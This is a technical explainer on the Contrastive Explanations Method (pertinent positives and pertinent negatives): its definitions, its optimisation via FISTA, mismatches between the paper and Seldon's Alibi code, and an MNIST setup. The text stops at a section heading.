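# Contrastive explanations with pertinent positives and pertinent negatives: how they are defined, computed and used on handwritten digits and credit decisions

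## Explaining a decision by what is present and what is absent

A contrastive explanation gives the reason for one outcome rather than another. Machine learning researchers use such explanations for single decisions by computer programs, such as labelling a handwritten mark as one digit rather than another or turning down a loan application. One form consists of two short lists: the pertinent positive (PP), which contains what is present in the input and sufficient for the decision, and the pertinent negative (PN), which contains what is absent and would change the decision if added.

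A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For handwritten digits, the input is a scanned image of 28 by 28 grey pixels, and the classes are the digits 0 to 9. The classifier computes a number for each class, called the class score, and outputs the class with the highest score. Some classifiers report scores as probabilities, while others report raw values, called logits, from which one can compute probabilities. If a classifier labels an image 3, the scores show how far 3 ranked above the other digits, but not why. In a neural network, the scores result from a long chain of arithmetic whose steps mean nothing to a human reader, so people call such a model a black box. In a stricter sense, a black box is a model whose inner workings an outsider cannot see at all, although the outsider can send it inputs and read the scores.

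*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses both what is present in an image and what is absent from it to explain why a network classified a handwritten digit as a 3. Some of the image's pixels, which look like a 3 on their own, are enough for the network to output 3. The image also lacks a small horizontal line at the top, and adding that line makes the network output 5.

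### Fact and foil

The philosopher Peter Lipton gave a reason to mention the 5 even though the question was only why the image is a 3. His *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) sets out a causal model, on which explaining an event means giving its cause. But an event has many causes, and most of them explain nothing to the person asking. His later paper *Making a Difference* uses the example of a famine in India. A peasant there may cite the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization may cite the government's failure to stock food. The two need not disagree, because the peasant is explaining why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the official why there is one in India rather than in other countries.

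Lipton calls the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications and urged computer scientists to take this distinction seriously, because people who ask "why?" nearly always have a foil in mind, even if they don't state it. For example, "because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not to why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either. Some philosophers, including Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, hold that certain why-questions have no foil and are simply requests for information, usually out of curiosity.

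Lipton proposes that a contrastive explanation must cite a cause in the history of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of that disease, only if Jones did not also have syphilis. Contrastive explanations are attractive for explaining what software does because they can be short. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why it labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle, it is enough to say that the animal in the picture has eight legs and a beetle has six, without mentioning eyes, wings or stingers.

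The 2018 method departs from this picture in that the user does not choose the foil. The search for a PN ends at whichever class the smallest addition reaches, so a user who expected an 8 is still told about the 5. Miller holds that the foil comes from the person asking, and that a system's designers have to elicit or infer it. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) goes further and takes the decision-maker's own reasoning as the foil, because the explanation is meant to close a gap in that reasoning. The nearest class is only a guess at what a puzzled reader had in mind, though often a sensible one, since a 3 and a 5 look alike.

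### A term from the clinic

The term "pertinent negative" comes from medicine. In the University of Washington's *Oral Case Presentations*, a guide for medical students, pertinent negatives are the risk factors and symptoms of the affected organ system that the patient does not have. Students include them when presenting a case because colleagues need them to think through the diagnosis. Dhurandhar and colleagues cite Amy Herman for the term. According to Big Think's *Visual Intelligence*, Herman first taught observation to medical students and later adapted the course for the New York City Police Department, since detectives also have to notice what is absent.

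Dhurandhar and colleagues illustrate pertinent positives and pertinent negatives with a patient who has a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum (mucus from the lungs) or chills. The three symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills makes flu the more likely diagnosis. Cough, cold and fever are therefore the pertinent positives, and sputum and chills are the pertinent negatives.

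This is a schematic example, and nobody should diagnose by it. *A Clinical Diagnostic Model for Predicting Influenza among Young Adult Military Personnel*, a study from Singapore, compared patients who had influenza with patients who had other feverish respiratory illnesses, and chills pointed towards influenza, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.52. (The comparison group was not made up of pneumonia patients in particular, so the result does not flatly contradict the example.)

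"Pertinent negative" has a narrower meaning in computer science than in medicine. A medical student may list every relevant symptom that the patient lacks, while Dhurandhar and colleagues include only the smallest set of absent features that would change the classification if they were added.

### The definitions

Both notions depend on a choice that is easy to overlook. Each feature of the input, whether a pixel, a symptom or a line on a loan form, needs a base value: the value that stands for "nothing there". For a pixel in the digit images the base value is black. Given base values for all features, the definitions are:

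- A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that keeps the original class when every other feature takes its base value.
- A pertinent negative is a minimal addition to the input that changes its class, and that must therefore stay absent for the decision to stand.

A PP is found only by removing things from the input, and a PN only by adding them. This rule separates the method from closely related work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. The attacker can add and remove things at once, so the altered input may fool the classifier without helping a person explain its decision in the form "because these are present and those are absent".

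In symbols, let $x_0$ be the input, let $\mathrm{Pred}(x)$ be the list of class scores for an input $x$, and let $t_0$ be the class with the highest score at $x_0$. Dhurandhar and colleagues treat zero as the base value of every feature and search for a perturbation $\delta$, a list with one entry per feature. For a PP, $\delta$ may contain only what is already in $x_0$, and it must satisfy

$$\arg\max_i\,[\mathrm{Pred}(\delta)]_i = t_0 .$$

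For a PN, $\delta$ may contain only what $x_0$ lacks, and it must satisfy

$$\arg\max_i\,[\mathrm{Pred}(x_0+\delta)]_i \neq t_0 .$$

The expression $\arg\max_i$ gives the class with the highest score. In both cases $\delta$ should be as small as possible, by a measure that favours few non-zero entries. The classifier receives $\delta$ alone in the PP condition and the original input plus $\delta$ in the PN condition.

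The flu patient's symptoms can be written as $(1,1,1,0,0)$, where the entries stand for cough, cold, fever, sputum and chills, and 1 means present and 0 means absent. Adding the PN $(0,0,0,1,1)$ gives $(1,1,1,1,1)$, which changes the diagnosis to pneumonia. The PP is $(1,1,1,0,0)$, or a smaller set of symptoms if, for example, cough and fever alone would still be diagnosed as flu.

Cough, cold and fever can suffice for flu in the example, even though they also fit pneumonia, because sputum and chills are set to zero during the test. A zero here means that the patient does not have the symptom, not that nobody checked. A PP therefore only has to be sufficient when the other features are zero. Logicians use a stricter definition. In *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025), a sufficient reason must determine the class whatever values the remaining features take.

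Zero works as a base value for black-and-white digits and for symptoms. It works badly for an income, where zero is no blank but a very informative number. Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019), in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, therefore restated both definitions with a list $b$ of base values, which the user supplies or which the method estimates, for instance from the median of a numerical feature. A PP becomes the sparsest input $x$ that stays in the original class while no feature lies farther from its base value than it did before:

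$$|x-b| \le |x_0-b| \quad \text{for each feature.}$$

"Sparsest" means that as many features as possible sit exactly at their base values. A PN becomes the input closest to $x_0$ that falls in a different class while every feature lies at least as far from its base value as before:

$$|x-b| \ge |x_0-b| \quad \text{for each feature.}$$

These formulas measure how far a value is from the base value, but not in which direction. Suppose the base income is 40,000 and an applicant earns 50,000. A PN may raise the income to 60,000 or lower it to 25,000, because both are farther from 40,000 than 50,000 is. On a loan form, then, "present" means something like "unusual", and adding to a feature can mean lowering it.

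In *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out that no single pixel value means "no information" in a colour photograph, because the background can be any colour. Brightening the pixels of a dark object against a pale background would make the object fade from view, although the 2018 definition would count this as adding something.

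### Relevance, rules and counterfactuals

Most methods for explaining a single decision score the features present in the input. Dhurandhar and colleagues compared their own method with two of these. LIME (locally interpretable model-agnostic explanations) divides an image into patches and identifies the ones that matter for the class, while layer-wise relevance propagation gives each pixel a positive, neutral or negative relevance. The researchers object that the pixels such methods highlight may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the decision.

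A PN is a feature whose absence from the input counts in favour of the outcome, whereas a feature of negative relevance is present in the input and counts against the outcome. A sore throat had negative relevance for influenza in the Singapore data, where it made the diagnosis less likely (adjusted odds ratio 0.62), so a sore throat in a flu patient is evidence against the correct diagnosis. Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that someone who asks why an input belongs to a class wants the evidence for that classification, and that evidence against it is of secondary interest. That may be right for a doctor confirming a diagnosis, but it is less obvious for someone contesting a decision, who might start with whatever counted against it.

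An anchor is a rule that is enough to assign an input to a class. In the 2019 paper, Dhurandhar and colleagues give the example of the word "bad", which would make a sentence negative whatever its other words are. Wenink, in notes on explanation methods, likens a PP to an anchor, and both state a sufficient condition. But an anchor is meant to hold across inputs, and a dataset may contain none, whereas a PP applies to one input and, according to its inventors, almost always exists.

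A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that gets a different decision, and it may differ from the original in any direction. A PN is a counterfactual that can only add to the input. To turn the 3 into a 5, a counterfactual could erase part of the upper curve as well as draw a line, while a PN can only draw. Usage varies. Geibinger and colleagues list "contrastive explanation" and "counterfactual explanation" among several names for a minimal change that alters the classification. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* distinguishes the two. It describes a counterfactual as exploring changes to the input and a contrastive explanation as clarifying the difference between two outcomes, but notes that the distinction is less clear when there are only two classes. Credit decisions usually have only two, approval and refusal.

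### The method and its descendants

Dhurandhar, Chen and five co-authors at IBM Research and the University of Michigan published the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) in 2018. In 2019, Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues adapted it to tables of numerical and categorical data under the name MACEM, and Luss and colleagues extended CEM to colour images by adding recognisable attributes instead of brighter pixels. *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* (2020) uses pertinent positives and pertinent negatives from MACEM to build simpler models that people can read as a whole. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, gave up generality and worked out how to compute pertinent positives efficiently for many standard types of model. Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2021), in *Let the CAT out of the bag*, extended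 contrastive explanations to text, and *CELL your Model* (2024) extended them to the responses of large language models.

At every step, CEM's search uses the gradient, the set of rates at which the quantity it minimises changes as each pixel changes. Computing the gradient exactly means working backwards through the network, which requires access to the network itself. The 2018 paper describes its subject as a "black box classifier such as a deep neural network", but the classifier is a black box only in the looser sense that nobody can read reasons off its arithmetic. The description has persisted. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022), a review that counts CEM as the first contrastive method, contrasts it with a later method that needs the model's parameters and overstates its reach by presenting it as suitable for any black-box model.

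In 2019 Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledged that their earlier method assumed complete access to the model and worked only for differentiable models, those whose scores have gradients. These requirements exclude random forests and boosted trees, which combine many yes-or-no decision trees and are still among the strongest models for tabular data. They also exclude any neural network whose owner provides only its scores from a remote server.

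## The two optimisation problems and how they are solved

The definitions of a PP and a PN combine a condition on the class with a demand that the perturbation be small. A search that follows gradients cannot use the class condition as it stands: the predicted class stays the same under most tiny changes to the input and then flips, which gives the search no hint of where to go. Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore replace the condition with a penalty based on the class scores, which change gradually. They add further penalties for the size of the perturbation and for results that look untypical. A PN is then a solution of

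$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal X/x_0}\; c\,f_\kappa^{\mathrm{neg}}(x_0,\delta)+\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2+\gamma\,\|x_0+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x_0+\delta)\|_2^2 ,$$

and a PP is a solution of

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal X\cap x_0}\; c\,f_\kappa^{\mathrm{pos}}(x_0,\delta)+\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2+\gamma\,\|\delta-\mathrm{AE}(\delta)\|_2^2 .$$

In both formulas, $f$ is the class term, which is low when the class condition holds. The expression $\|\delta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $\delta$, and $\|\delta\|_2^2$ is the sum of their squares. $\mathrm{AE}(x)$ is the output of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild typical data. The weights $c$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of the class term, the absolute changes and the autoencoder term relative to the squared changes, whose weight is always 1.

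The symbols under "min" are the feasible sets, which contain the perturbations that the search may consider. $\mathcal X/x_0$ stands for what the input lacks and $\mathcal X\cap x_0$ for what it contains. If 0 is black and 1 is white, a PN can only brighten pixels, and a PP can give each pixel any brightness between 0 and its original value. The notation does not specify whether a PN may brighten a pixel that is already grey, but the algorithm of Dhurandhar and colleagues permits this because it allows every $\delta$ with entries between 0 and 1.

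### The class term and its origin in attacks

For a PN the class term is

$$f_\kappa^{\mathrm{neg}}(x_0,\delta)=\max\Big\{[\mathrm{Pred}(x_0+\delta)]_{t_0}-\max_{i\neq t_0}[\mathrm{Pred}(x_0+\delta)]_i,\;-\kappa\Big\}.$$

The difference inside the braces is the original class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. If an image scores 9 for the digit 3, 7 for 5 and 4 for 8, the lead is 2, and the search can reduce the penalty by changing pixels so that the lead shrinks. Once the 5 is ahead by the margin $\kappa$, the penalty stays at $-\kappa$ however much further ahead the 5 gets. The class term then no longer affects the search, and the other terms pull $\delta$ back towards zero. A function that slopes and then goes flat in this way is called a hinge.

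The class term for a PP has the opposite sign, and the classifier receives $\delta$ alone:

$$f_\kappa^{\mathrm{pos}}(x_0,\delta)=\max\Big\{\max_{i\neq t_0}[\mathrm{Pred}(\delta)]_i-[\mathrm{Pred}(\delta)]_{t_0},\;-\kappa\Big\}.$$

It reaches its minimum when the original class leads every other class by at least $\kappa$.

Both formulas come from research on adversarial examples. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) looked for the smallest change that makes a network output a class the attacker chooses, and compared seven candidate penalties. The best was the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the chosen class, set to zero if negative. With this penalty and a target class picked at random, the attack succeeded on every digit image they tried. When they computed the same difference from probabilities instead of logits,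 it succeeded on only 44 to 74 per cent of images, depending on how they kept the pixels within range.

Carlini and Wagner attribute the failures of two other probability-based penalties to how unevenly the probabilities change. Around a confidently classified image they barely change, so $c$ has to be very large for the search to move at all. Closer to the boundary between classes the gradient is far larger, and with the same $c$ the penalty outweighs the term that keeps the change small. In their measurements the gradient grew from about $2^{-20}$ at the original image to $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. The definition of CEM allows either probabilities or logits, but Dhurandhar and colleagues used logits for the digits.

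In their final attack, Carlini and Wagner lowered the cut-off from zero to $-\kappa$ so that an attacker could require the classifier to be confident in its mistake. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, kept this loss and added the penalty $\beta\|\delta\|_1$. *EAD*'s lead author, Pin-Yu Chen, is also joint first author of the 2018 paper with Dhurandhar. An attack can be untargeted, meaning that any wrong class will do, or targeted at one class. The PN's class term is *EAD*'s untargeted loss, and the PP's is *EAD*'s targeted loss with the original class as the target. That target would be pointless in an attack, since the image is already in that class, but it becomes a real constraint when the classifier is given only $\delta$.

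Dhurandhar and colleagues changed the attack by restricting what $\delta$ may contain, testing the PP by itself, and adding the autoencoder term.

At each step, the untargeted loss pushes only towards the rival class that is strongest at that moment, so the foil it reaches need not be the class that the smallest addition would reach. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a quicker but often less accurate substitute for attacking every class in turn and keeping the closest result. Someone who wants to know why the image is not an 8 could instead use the targeted loss with 8 as the target.

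### Small changes and typical results

The sum $\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2$ is an elastic net, which statisticians use to pick out a few relevant features from many. The squared term adds only 0.0001 for a change of 0.01, so with that term alone, removing a faint change altogether would barely reduce the penalty. The absolute-value term adds $\beta$ per unit however small the change is, which favours setting weak entries to exactly zero.

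Chen and colleagues measured the effect of $\beta$ on attacks against a digit classifier. When they raised $\beta$ from 0 to 0.01, the average sum of absolute pixel changes fell from 22.6 to 13.6, while the largest change to any one pixel rose from 0.51 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the attacks still succeeded. The changes were more concentrated, as they need to be in an explanation that a person can read.

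An elastic net gives the same penalty to a short pen stroke and a scatter of specks with the same pixel values. The autoencoder term separates them by penalising the squared difference between an image and its reconstruction, because an autoencoder trained on digits reconstructs a digit-like image well and a speckled one badly. For a PN, the input with the addition must look typical of the data. For a PP, $\delta$ alone must, so the fragment itself has to resemble something in the data. Dhurandhar and colleagues set $\gamma$ to zero when they have no accurate autoencoder. On images, the term tends to make the highlighted strokes thicker.

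### An example by hand

A classifier with three features and two classes is enough to show what the objectives do. Let every feature lie between 0 and 1, let the base value be 0, and let class A lead class B by

$$4x_1+2x_2-6x_3-1 .$$

The input is $(1,\,0.5,\,0)$. Its lead is $4+1-0-1=4$, so the classifier outputs A. We set $\kappa=0$, leave out the autoencoder, and assume the solution meets the class condition exactly, with the two classes tied.

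A PP can use only the first two features, because the third is already at its base value. The tie requires $4\delta_1+2\delta_2=1$. Among all the pairs that satisfy this equation, the cheapest is the one at which a little more lead costs the same whichever feature supplies it. Increasing $\delta_1$ slightly costs $2\delta_1+\beta$ per unit and adds 4 to the lead, while increasing $\delta_2$ costs $2\delta_2+\beta$ and adds 2. Hence

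$$\frac{2\delta_1+\beta}{4}=\frac{2\delta_2+\beta}{2},$$

and together the two equations give

$$\delta^{\mathrm{pos}}=\Big(0.2+\tfrac{\beta}{10},\;\;0.1-\tfrac{\beta}{5},\;\;0\Big).$$

With $\beta=0.1$ the PP is $(0.21,\,0.08,\,0)$. For any $\beta\geq 0.5$ it is $(0.25,\,0,\,0)$. The weight on absolute changes, $\beta$, therefore determines whether the explanation includes two features or one for the same classifier and input.

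The PP also keeps only about a fifth of the first feature's value. An explanation of the form "A because $x_1$ is present" omits that the optimiser has reduced $x_1$ as far as the class condition allows. The PP keeps more when the margin is larger. With $\kappa=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, it is $(0.41,\,0.18,\,0)$.

For a PN the search may only add. Raising the first two features would help A, and the first is at its maximum anyway, so only the third is of use. It has to cancel a lead of 4 at 6 per unit, which gives

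$$\delta^{\mathrm{neg}}=\big(0,\;0,\;\tfrac23\big).$$

An attacker can find a smaller change, measured by the sum of squares, by also lowering the first two features. The smallest unrestricted change is $(-0.29,\,-0.14,\,0.43)$, with a sum of squares of 0.29, compared with 0.44 for the PN. The PN is smaller when measured by the sum of absolute changes, at 0.67 compared with 0.86 for the attack. If $\beta$ were 8/3 or more in this example, the attacker would choose the PN even without the restriction to additions.

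### The search, step by step

The two problems can't be solved by hand for a neural network, so Dhurandhar and colleagues search for solutions with projected FISTA. *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems* (Beck and Teboulle, 2009) introduced FISTA for tasks such as sharpening blurred photographs. The algorithm handles the absolute-value penalty separately from the rest of the objective because the penalty has a kink at zero. A sparse solution needs many entries at exactly zero, but ordinary gradient descent jumps back and forth across the kink and rarely lands on it.

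Chen and colleagues had found that the absolute-value penalty had little effect without shrinkage and thresholding. When they added the penalty to the optimiser that Carlini and Wagner had used, raising $\beta$ to 0.01 reduced the average sum of absolute changes only from 22.5 to 22.3. When they used shrinkage and thresholding instead, it fell from 22.6 to 13.6.

Let $g$ be the objective without the term $\beta\|\delta\|_1$. The search keeps two lists of numbers, the current perturbation $\delta^{(k)}$ and a look-ahead point $y^{(k)}$, which both start at zero. Each iteration has four parts.

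1. The gradient step moves from the look-ahead point in the direction that lowers $g$ fastest: $z=y^{(k)}-\alpha_k\nabla g(y^{(k)})$, where $\alpha_k$ is the step size.
2. The soft threshold $S_\beta$ moves every entry of $z$ towards zero by $\beta$, and sets an entry to zero if it is no farther than $\beta$ from it.
3. The projection returns the result to the feasible set. For a PN it replaces negative entries with 0 and entries above 1 with 1. The outcome is $\delta^{(k+1)}$.
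4. Momentum carries the search on in the direction in which it has just moved. The new look-ahead point is $\delta^{(k+1)}+\frac{k}{k+3}\big(\delta^{(k+1)}-\delta^{(k)}\big)$, again projected onto the feasible set.

The first iteration of the search for the PP of the three-feature classifier illustrates these steps, with $c=10$, $\beta=0.1$ and a step size of 0.01. At $\delta=0$, class B has the highest score and the gradient of $g$ is $(-40,\,-20,\,60)$. The gradient step gives $(0.4,\,0.2,\,-0.6)$, the soft threshold changes this to $(0.3,\,0.1,\,-0.5)$, and the projection replaces the forbidden third entry with 0, giving $(0.3,\,0.1,\,0)$. The momentum factor is zero in this iteration.

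The classifier already assigns $(0.3,\,0.1,\,0)$ to A, with a lead of 0.4. The class term is therefore flat in the second iteration, and the size penalties alone shrink the perturbation to about $(0.19,\,0,\,0)$, which the classifier assigns to B. The third iteration moves it back into A.

Because the search keeps crossing the boundary like this, its last iterate is not necessarily the best. Dhurandhar and colleagues consider all the iterates, discard those that fail the class condition, and keep the one with the smallest $\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2$. The autoencoder term affects which perturbations the search visits but not this final choice, even when $\gamma$ is 100. If two visited perturbations both meet the class condition, the method prefers the smaller, even if the larger looks more like real data.

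### Choosing the weight of the class term

If $c$ is too small, the objective is lower at a point that incurs the class penalty than at any point that meets the condition. In the example, with $\beta=0.1$, increasing the lead at the solution raises the other terms of the objective by $(2\times0.21+0.1)/4=0.13$ per unit, so $c$ must exceed 0.13. With $c=0.1$, the exact minimum of the objective is at $(0.15,\,0.05,\,0)$, which the classifier assigns to B.

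This threshold is not known in advance, so Dhurandhar and colleagues run the whole search nine times with different values of $c$. They start at 0.1 and multiply $c$ by 10 whenever a search finds nothing that meets the class condition. After a success they lower $c$ by averaging, though their description is unclear about which values they average.

The software company Seldon maintains Alibi, an open-source library whose version of CEM extends the code that Dhurandhar and colleagues released. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cem* shows that after a success, the next $c$ is halfway between the largest value that has failed and the smallest that has worked. If every search found its exact minimum, the nine values in the example would be 0.1, 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.213, 0.156, 0.128, 0.142 and 0.135, approaching 0.13.

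Searching for the smallest $c$ that works would not help in this example, because every $c$ above 0.13 has the same exact minimum. It does help with real networks, where the result depends on the path the search takes. Carlini and Wagner found that a large $c$ makes the first steps greedy, so the search moves quickly towards the new class without limiting the size of the change and ends at a poor solution. On digits, the smallest $c$ that worked gave a result within 5 per cent of the best they could find in 70 per cent of cases, and within 30 per cent of it in 98 per cent of cases.

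Most of the published settings descend from the elastic-net attack. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.cem* lists the defaults of the software.

| Setting | Chen and colleagues | Dhurandhar and colleagues | Seldon (defaults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $\beta$ of absolute changes | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight $\gamma$ of autoencoder term | no such term | 0 or 100 | 0 |
| First value of $c$ | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |
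| Values of $c$ tried | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Steps for each value | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Initial step size | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The step size shrinks during each search. In Seldon's code it is proportional to the square root of the share of steps still to come, so it has halved after 750 of the 1,000 steps and reaches zero at the end. Seldon's *CEM*, the user documentation, recommends testing how robust the published weights are in each new application, since they come from simple examples. (Where a user can only query a model, the software estimates the gradients numerically.)

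### A margin that the selection rule misses

The formulas in the 2018 paper and the working code use different criteria for a successful search. As printed, the class term has a minimum of $-\kappa$, but the rule for choosing the final perturbation allows only iterates where that term equals 0.

If $\kappa$ is 0, the two statements agree. But if $\kappa$ is 0.5, for example, an iterate that gives the new class a lead of 0.5 or more has a class term of $-0.5$, and the rule as printed would reject it. The rule would accept only an exact tie, which a search in small steps will almost never reach.

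Seldon's code uses a shifted version of the same function,

$$\max\{\text{gap}+\kappa,\;0\}=\max\{\text{gap},\;-\kappa\}+\kappa ,$$

where "gap" is the difference between class scores in the original formula. Adding a constant changes neither the gradient nor the location of the minimum. The shifted function equals 0 exactly when the margin is met, so the selection rule now makes sense. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the guide to a software library of attacks and defences, also describes the attack of Carlini and Wagner as a search for the smallest $c$ whose solution has a loss of 0. Dhurandhar and colleagues probably had the shifted form in mind and printed the other.

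Another possible repair is to accept any solution with a loss of at most 0, as Carlini and Wagner do. Applied to the printed formula, this rule would guarantee a change of class (or a tie) but not the margin, since a solution that puts another class ahead by only 0.1 would be accepted even with $\kappa=0.5$. The code enforces the whole margin by adding $\kappa$ to the original class's score for a PN, or subtracting it for a PP, before comparing the classes. A comment in Alibi's *Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) applied to MNIST* likewise describes $\kappa$ as the minimum difference needed.

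The slip probably did not harm the original results, because Dhurandhar and colleagues also used $\kappa=0$, according to Seldon's documentation. It matters to anyone who implements the method from the paper and wants a positive margin. A positive margin is useful because with $\kappa=0$ the lowest-loss solution is a tie, as in the hand-worked example, and a tiny rounding error can decide which class is predicted.

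### A threshold that is too strong

The other discrepancy, which affects every run, is in the soft threshold. In Beck and Teboulle's algorithm, the threshold is the weight of the absolute-value penalty multiplied by the step size, here $\alpha\beta$. Dhurandhar and colleagues write only $\beta$, and Seldon's code also uses $\beta$ alone.

The standard threshold follows from what the step is meant to achieve. After the gradient step has produced $z$, the algorithm looks for a point that stays near $z$ and has a small absolute-value penalty:

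$$\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{2\alpha}\|\delta-z\|_2^2+\beta\|\delta\|_1 .$$

For a positive entry, setting the derivative to zero gives $(\delta_i-z_i)/\alpha+\beta=0$, so the entry shrinks by $\alpha\beta$ to $\delta_i=z_i-\alpha\beta$. If $z_i$ is no larger than $\alpha\beta$, the minimum is at zero.

Now consider a feature that is still at zero. The gradient step takes it to a distance of $\alpha\,|\partial g/\partial\delta_i|$ from zero, and it stays away from zero only if this distance exceeds the threshold. The two versions therefore require

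$$\Big|\frac{\partial g}{\partial\delta_i}\Big|>\beta\quad\text{(standard)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Big|\frac{\partial g}{\partial\delta_i}\Big|>\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\quad\text{(as printed)}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the standard algorithm needs a gradient above 0.1, while the printed one needs a gradient above 10. At a constant step size, the printed update is the same as the standard update for a problem that gives absolute changes a weight of 10 instead of 0.1.

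The likely source is a proof in the supplement to the elastic-net attack. Chen and colleagues derive the threshold from the minimisation above with $\tfrac12$ in place of $\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}$, which amounts to a step size of 1, and then combine it with gradient steps of a different size. They also report a symptom of this on small colour photographs, where raising $\beta$ from 0.005 to 0.05 increased the average sum of absolute changes from 5.2 to 6.6, even when they selected results by that sum. They attribute such increases to "excessive shrinking and thresholding". Their usual $\beta$ of 0.001 gives an effective weight of 0.1 at the first step. CEM with $\beta=0.1$ starts with an effective weight a hundred times as large.

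In the hand-worked example, the first feature of the PP can leave zero only if $4c>10$, that is, if $c>2.5$, and the second only if $c>5$. The searches at $c=0.1$ and $c=1$ never move, and a solver log for a loan applicant shows the same behaviour. For $c$ between 2.5 and 5, the search can return only an answer that uses just the first feature, although the true solution at $\beta=0.1$ uses both.

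The problem is worse with class probabilities, which Seldon's software is written for, than with logits. At the input $(1,\,0.5,\,0)$, A's logit leads by 4, which gives A a probability of 98 per cent, and the gap between the probabilities changes about 28 times more slowly than the gap between the logits. To move the third feature and begin a PN, $c$ has to exceed 1.7 with logits but 47 with probabilities. The search can get past 47 because it multiplies $c$ by 10 after each failure, but it uses up some of its nine or ten attempts doing so.

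The stronger threshold produces shorter explanations, which people want, but $\beta$ no longer has the meaning that the objective gives it. The step size should affect only how the search proceeds, yet it now also affects which features appear in the explanation. Halving the step size has the same effect on sparsity as doubling $\beta$.

The decaying step size makes this problem worse. After 750 steps, a feature at zero needs a gradient above 20 to move, and after 990 steps it needs one above 100. Features that have already moved still lose 0.1 at every step, while the gradient steps restore less each time, so the perturbation tends to shrink to zero late in the run. Keeping the best iterate from the whole run prevents this from affecting the result.

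### Local minima

Beck and Teboulle proved that the gap between FISTA's objective value and the minimum shrinks in proportion to $1/k^2$ after $k$ steps. Their proof assumes that both parts of the objective are convex, which for a smooth function means that it curves upwards everywhere, and that the gradient of the part without the absolute values does not change abruptly. In CEM, this gradient changes abruptly even for the three-feature classifier, because the hinge has a kink at the solution. With a neural network, the objective is also not convex.

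A small addition to the example shows what can go wrong. Give the classifier a fourth feature that is 0 in the input and lowers A's lead by

$$40\,\max(x_4-0.1,\;0).$$

Neural networks commonly use units that output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. Raising $x_4$ to 0.2 would cancel the lead of 4, which makes $(0,\,0,\,0,\,0.2)$ a far smaller PN than $(0,\,0,\,\tfrac23,\,0)$. But the slope in that direction is zero at $x_4=0$, so the gradient step never moves the fourth feature, whatever the value of $c$, and the search returns $(0,\,0,\,\tfrac23,\,0)$. This is a local minimum, meaning that every slightly different perturbation is worse, even though a much better one exists farther away.

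Carlini and Wagner dealt with the problem by starting their search from several random points near the original image. Seldon's code starts every search from the original input, as the 2018 paper prescribes, so the repeated searches differ only in $c$. *A Field Guide to Forward-Backward Splitting* (2014), a review of the family of algorithms that includes FISTA, warns that their performance is highly sensitive to implementation details such as the step size and the starting point.

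With tabular data, the feasible set can also block the search. For the applicant who earns 50,000 against a base income of 40,000, no PN may put the income between 30,000 and 50,000. If a step lowers the income to 48,000, Seldon's code resets it to 50,000. The search can reach incomes below 30,000 only if a single step crosses the whole gap, so in practice it will usually explore only increases.

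A pertinent negative (PN) returned by the search is an addition that changes the class, but it is not guaranteed to be the smallest one. If no iterate passes the class test, Seldon's code logs the warning "No PN found!", though a PN may still exist.

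## Handwritten digits

Dhurandhar and colleagues first tried CEM on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Digits suit the method because black is an obvious base value and anyone who can read can judge whether an added stroke makes sense.

### The classifier and the autoencoder

The classifier is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to detect local patterns such as edges. It has two blocks, each with two layers of 3-by-3 filters followed by a layer that halves the image's width and height. Each filter layer has 32 filters in the first block and 64 in the second. Three final layers, of 200, 200 and 10 units, combine the results into one logit per digit. The network classified about 99.4 per cent of the test images correctly.

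The autoencoder compresses the 784 pixels of an image into a 14-by-14 grid of numbers, then rebuilds the image from them. Each number depends on a patch of only 10 by 10 pixels, so the autoencoder can learn what a pen stroke looks like but little about the shape of a whole digit. Alibi's worked example for MNIST uses the same design, which has just 5,250 adjustable weights.

The base value is less straightforward here than the definitions suggest, because pixel values run from −0.5 for black to 0.5 for white, making 0 a mid-grey. Taken literally, the range of 0 to 0.5 that Dhurandhar and colleagues give for additions would let a PN brighten a black pixel only to mid-grey. Alibi's example treats the background as the least informative value but sets the no-information value to −1, which is darker than any pixel can be, so any brightening counts as an addition.

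### Strokes that change the digit

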